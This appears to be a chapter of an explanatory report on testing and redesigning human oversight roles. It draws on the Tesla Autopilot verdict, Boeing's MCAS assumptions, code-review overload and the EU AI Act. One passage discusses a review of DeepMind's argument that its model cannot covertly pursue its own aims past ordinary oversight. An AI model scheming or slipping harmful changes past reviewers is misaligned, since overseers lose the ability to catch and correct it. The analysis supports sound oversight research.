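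Tesla challenged the verdict after the trial, telling the trial court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026,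 when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies predict that car manufacturers will abandon new safety features for fear of lawsuits. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers predicts the opposite, because companies that pay for defects have a reason to fix them. Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. Still, there is a good argument for placing some of the cost on the manufacturer even when the driver behaved badly. Although McGee could have prevented this crash by leaving his phone on the floor, only Tesla could change how its cars respond when other drivers drop theirs.

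## Testing and redesigning an oversight role

A court decides who should pay after an overseer has failed. Before that happens, the organisation that creates the job can check whether anyone could do it well. Six questions cover most of what it needs to know:

1. Which failures must the overseer catch, and how would each one show?
2. Does she have enough time?
3. Does she have information that does not come from the system itself?
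4. Can she stop the system, and what would it cost her personally?
5. Does she get practice and feedback?
6. Does she catch faults that somebody has planted?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an overseer who cannot see a failure will not catch it, however much time and authority she has. The planted faults come last because they test whether the organisation answered the other questions correctly.

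### Which failures, and how they would show

An instruction to "check the AI's output" leaves the overseer to guess what to look for. An insurance clerk who compares AI-written summaries with claim files, for example, can detect an invented payment by looking for it in the file, but she will notice that a summary omits an earlier claim only if she reads the whole file. If the system describes claimants from one region as slightly less credible, no single summary will look wrong.

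Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a similar problem in hiring. An AI system picks candidates for interview, and its provider expects every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer would struggle to tell bias from chance. The same rates among a thousand women and a thousand men would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but only someone who looked at the totals would see them.

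Some failures therefore need a different overseer. Gaube and colleagues make this point in a framework they developed at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They separate the task, including the AI system and its users, from the oversight of that task, which has its own people, tools and rules. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on one patient (real-time oversight). A developer tracks the results over many patients and retrains the system if they get worse (systemic oversight). A compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce the hospital's legal obligations (compliance oversight). In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the effect.

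The framework also sets out the conditions for monitoring and intervening. Signs of a failure must be available to the overseer, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. She must then be able to act, and some useful action must exist. These conditions help to show where oversight broke down. At Tempe, the operator could have seen Herzberg but was not looking, so she missed an available sign. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any useful action.

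Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. This finding is useful, but it came from the template's own designers, who did not compare organisations that used the template with others that didn't. A completed template also describes work as imagined, which may differ from how the work is done. The group lists measuring whether oversight works as an open problem.

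### Whether there is time

Simple arithmetic can show whether a reviewer has enough time. A reviewer who has to check 600 items in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper review takes three minutes, she can do 160. If 1 per cent of the items are faulty, six faulty items arrive each day.

| What the organisation checks | Reviewer hours a day | Share of faults missed in the items checked | Faulty items that pass each day |
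|---|---|---|---|
| All 600, at 48 seconds each | 8 | 90% | 5.4 |
| All 600, at 48 seconds each | 8 | 30% | 1.8 |
| A random 160, at three minutes each | 8 | 30% | 4.9 |
| All 600, at three minutes each | 30 | 30% | 1.8 |

The two miss rates are only illustrations from the earlier discussion of rare targets, so the organisation has to measure the rate for its own task.

If haste pushes the miss rate to 90 per cent, the reviewer would find more faults by checking 160 random items properly and letting the rest through. A hurried look at everything is better only if it finds more than 19 per cent of the faults. Hurried review can also cost more per fault found. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the hurried check finds 0.6 faults a day at $500 per fault. Careful review of all 600 items needs nearly four people, who find 4.2 faults a day at about $270 per fault.

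*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

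By the end, developers were each producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total volume had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

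| For every 100 pull requests at the start | At the start | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold, while the number with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. But if reviewers had kept up their old standard as the volume grew, they would probably have written more comments, because the typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

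There were no obvious signs of damage, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps much of the old review had caught little of importance. But developers reverse a change only after somebody has noticed a problem, and He and colleagues cannot rule out defects that take longer to surface. They advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. This company's target counted merged changes, so managers could reach it without noticing what had happened to the reviews.

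### Information, authority and practice

An overseer needs evidence that the system did not produce. The insurance clerk has the claim file, but if the AI system also chose which pages to show her, she would be checking its summary against its own selection. A manager can ask what evidence the clerk would still have if everything the system produced were removed from her screen. An explanation from the system is not independent evidence, because it may be wrong in the same way as the answer. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect AI advice.

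An overseer also needs the authority to act on what she finds. Formal authority is easy to check, but the personal consequences of using it are harder to assess, especially where, as Gaube and colleagues warn, productivity targets reward people for accepting AI output quickly. One way to estimate how serious those consequences are is to count needless stops. Having none is a bad sign, though managers may be proud of it. In the earlier model of a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, the fewer sound items she stops, the more faulty ones she misses.

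| Sound items that she stops | Faulty items that she misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% |

An organisation that reprimands an operator for more than one needless stop in a thousand is in effect asking her to miss most of the faults, regardless of her job description. The organisation should find out what happened to the last few people who stopped the system and turned out to be wrong.

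An overseer gets little practice at handling faults when the system rarely fails. If one item in 10,000 is faulty, a reviewer who sees 600 a day meets a fault about every 17 working days. If she misses 90 per cent of them, she finds one about every eight months. The organisation then has to pay for other practice, such as simulated cases or days when she does the task herself. Gaube and colleagues suggest that it should also decide which skills are worth paying to maintain, because it cannot maintain them all.

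Discussion with colleagues can provide some feedback. In the grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues found that overseers wanted to exchange views with one another, have clear responsibilities, understand how the AI system reached its decisions and contribute something meaningful. The researchers combined these wishes with an established theory of work design to produce twelve considerations for designing an oversight interface. The wishes came from four small groups, so they are more useful as questions to ask one's own overseers than as findings about overseers in general.

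### Assumptions about people that nobody tested

Boeing relied on an untested assumption about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS did this at the wrong time, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it made that judgment.

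Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determined how strict the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training would be, so the assumption about pilots allowed Boeing to meet a lower standard for these.

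Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they could feel the control column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might set off MCAS. On both flights that crashed, a wrong reading from one of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air set off MCAS. The same reading made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and made the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The crews therefore faced several confusing problems at once, instead of the single clear one tested in the simulator.

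In October 2018, a Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes before their aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the procedure required. The aircraft still tended to pitch down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board.

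A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The captain switched the motor off, then on again, and off once more when the problem came back. According to the NTSB, the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The safe flight was therefore evidence against Boeing's assumption, though someone who looked only at the outcome would have counted it as support.

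The NTSB relied on preliminary information, and its officials stressed at the time that they were not analysing the accident pilots' actions. Its report does not settle how much the crews contributed to the crashes, but it does show that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to a realistic failure. Two of its seven recommendations asked the FAA to make manufacturers, including Boeing, consider every alert that might accompany a failure. Another asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, a need that a joint FAA-industry study had identified in 2002. A HEART calculation would not have been enough, because the analyst would still have needed to know which alerts would sound together.

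Arguments that an AI system is safe can also rely on untested human review. Google DeepMind published a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind supported this premise with little more than a short paragraph about how well companies have overseen their employees.

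The reviewers give two counterexamples in which ordinary controls let a harmful change through without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

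Both failures were accidents, so they provide little evidence about how well review stops deliberate sabotage. We also can't tell from two failures how many harmful changes reviewers have caught. But they do refute the claim that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm. A developer that wants to rely on its reviewers should measure how often they catch harmful changes.

### What planted faults can show

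An organisation plants a fault by putting an item it knows to be faulty among the real ones, recording whether the overseer catches it, and removing it before it can do harm. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a passenger's bag.

A small test is enough to tell a working check from one that barely works. Suppose the insurance company wants to know whether its clerk misses 30 or 90 per cent of faulty summaries, and plants ten of them. She has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least four if her long-run miss rate is 30 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance of finding no more than three if it is 90 per cent. To distinguish a miss rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent with the same confidence, the company would need to plant about 400.

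The company also has to keep the test from changing the performance it measures. People find a larger proportion of faults when faults are more common, and planting ten in one day would raise the share of faulty items from 1 to 2.6 per cent. Planting one a day for two working weeks would raise it only to about 1.2 per cent. The planted faults should arrive during normal work, with the usual queue and alerts, so that the test does not repeat the weakness of Boeing's simulator sessions.

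If several people take the test, the company can see whether a miss is common in the role or peculiar to one person. The company should tell its overseers that it plants faults. It should not punish individual misses, because a clerk who fears a reprimand can protect herself by flagging everything.

### Comparing the remedies

When overseers fail the test, the organisation can change the role in several ways. One is to keep planting faults, which can help by making faults less rare. The experiment with students described earlier gives this some support. However, overseers have to spend time on false cases, and they may get better only at catching faults that resemble the planted ones.

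Experimental evidence from Fleck and Mitroff's correction key also supports making errors reversible. The value of slowing a system down depends on how fast harm accumulates. Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second on average, so a 48-second check after the trouble began would have cost about $8 million. An automatic limit on the number of orders would have been far more useful than a more attentive person. A delay also slows the system, when speed is often the reason for automating, and it helps only if somebody can use the time, as nobody could during Uber's silent braking delay. Reversal is similarly limited, because somebody must first notice the fault.

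Better alerts can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to check. Suppose a separate program flags 90 per cent of the faulty items and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Of the 600 items in the earlier example, it flags about 65. The reviewer can spend three minutes on each and finish in a little over three hours. If she misses 30 per cent of the flagged faults, about 2.2 faulty items pass each day, only slightly more than when almost four people check every item carefully. If the program flagged half of the sound items instead of a tenth, she would need 15 hours, so this remedy is practical only when false alarms are kept low.

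The NTSB similarly recommended cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once. It based this on accidents and earlier research into emergencies, not on a trial of such a system. The main drawback is that people stop looking where there is no alert. In the example, nobody examines the other 535 items, so a new kind of fault could go unnoticed for months. The reviewer should use some of the time she saves to check a random sample of those items.

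A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers miss different faults. If each misses 30 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, 9 per cent of faults get past both. But suppose a fifth of the faults are hard to see, and each reader misses 90 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but 18 per cent now get past both, twice as many as before. A second reader also doubles the total time spent checking. If the readers are short of time, they may do better to divide the items and spend twice as long on each. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case.

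An overseer can also decide before she sees the AI system's answer, so that a wrong suggestion doesn't pull her towards the wrong decision. Wrong suggestions had this effect on the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, although it did not test whether deciding first would help. The benefit depends on what the organisation does when the overseer and the system disagree. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, a person who checked the machine let 169 faulty items pass and stopped 121 sound ones. If she decided independently and the organisation stopped every item that either she or the machine flagged, it would let only about 54 faulty items pass but would stop about 600 sound ones. She would also have to do the whole task every time, so the organisation would give up most of the labour it had hoped to save. This is easier to justify for a few serious decisions than for 600 routine ones.

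Sometimes the best remedy is to remove the human check. In the same example, an organisation that cares most about misses would do better with the machine alone. An organisation can test whether its own check helps by planting faults and comparing the results with and without the check. Removing a check that adds nothing saves money and ends the false reassurance it gave. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

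Removing the reviewer has drawbacks that a short test will not show. With nobody looking at individual cases, the organisation may be slow to notice a new kind of failure, and its staff will lose the skill to take over. It may be able to keep some of the benefit of review by having the reviewer check samples and totals instead of single decisions. She might then notice a pattern that no single case would reveal.

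### What the EU AI Act requires

European Union law will limit how far organisations can remove human oversight. The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product safety law already covers.

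Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on activemind.legal, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

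Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works in use.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. They argue that a warning in the manual would not satisfy the law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Their reading goes beyond the words "remain aware", and they acknowledge that legislators may have chosen weak wording because the science is unsettled. Strong measures could make overseers reject too many correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and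 the people affected by its decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the provider's duty under Article 14 to enable awareness of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. On practical grounds this is surely right. A clerk who has read a warning about the bias still has 48 seconds for each item, and many of the causes that psychologists have identified, such as workload, fatigue and the working environment, are also under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier base their argument on Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and support.

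Enforcement would be difficult because it is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it, and re-creating the overseer's work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could, for example, look for signs of inattention in the times at which an overseer approved each decision. They also propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

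A record of how overseers handled planted faults would be better evidence than a witness's opinion, because it would cover many decisions and the right answer to each would be known. If overseers caught few of the faults, a provider or deployer could hardly claim that its oversight was effective, even if its manual covered bias. Such a record would help less where people disagree about what counts as a fault. In the hiring example, selecting three women and four men is unfair under the provider's threshold, but the overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. The employer would therefore have to decide what counts as unfair before planting an unfair decision in the system.
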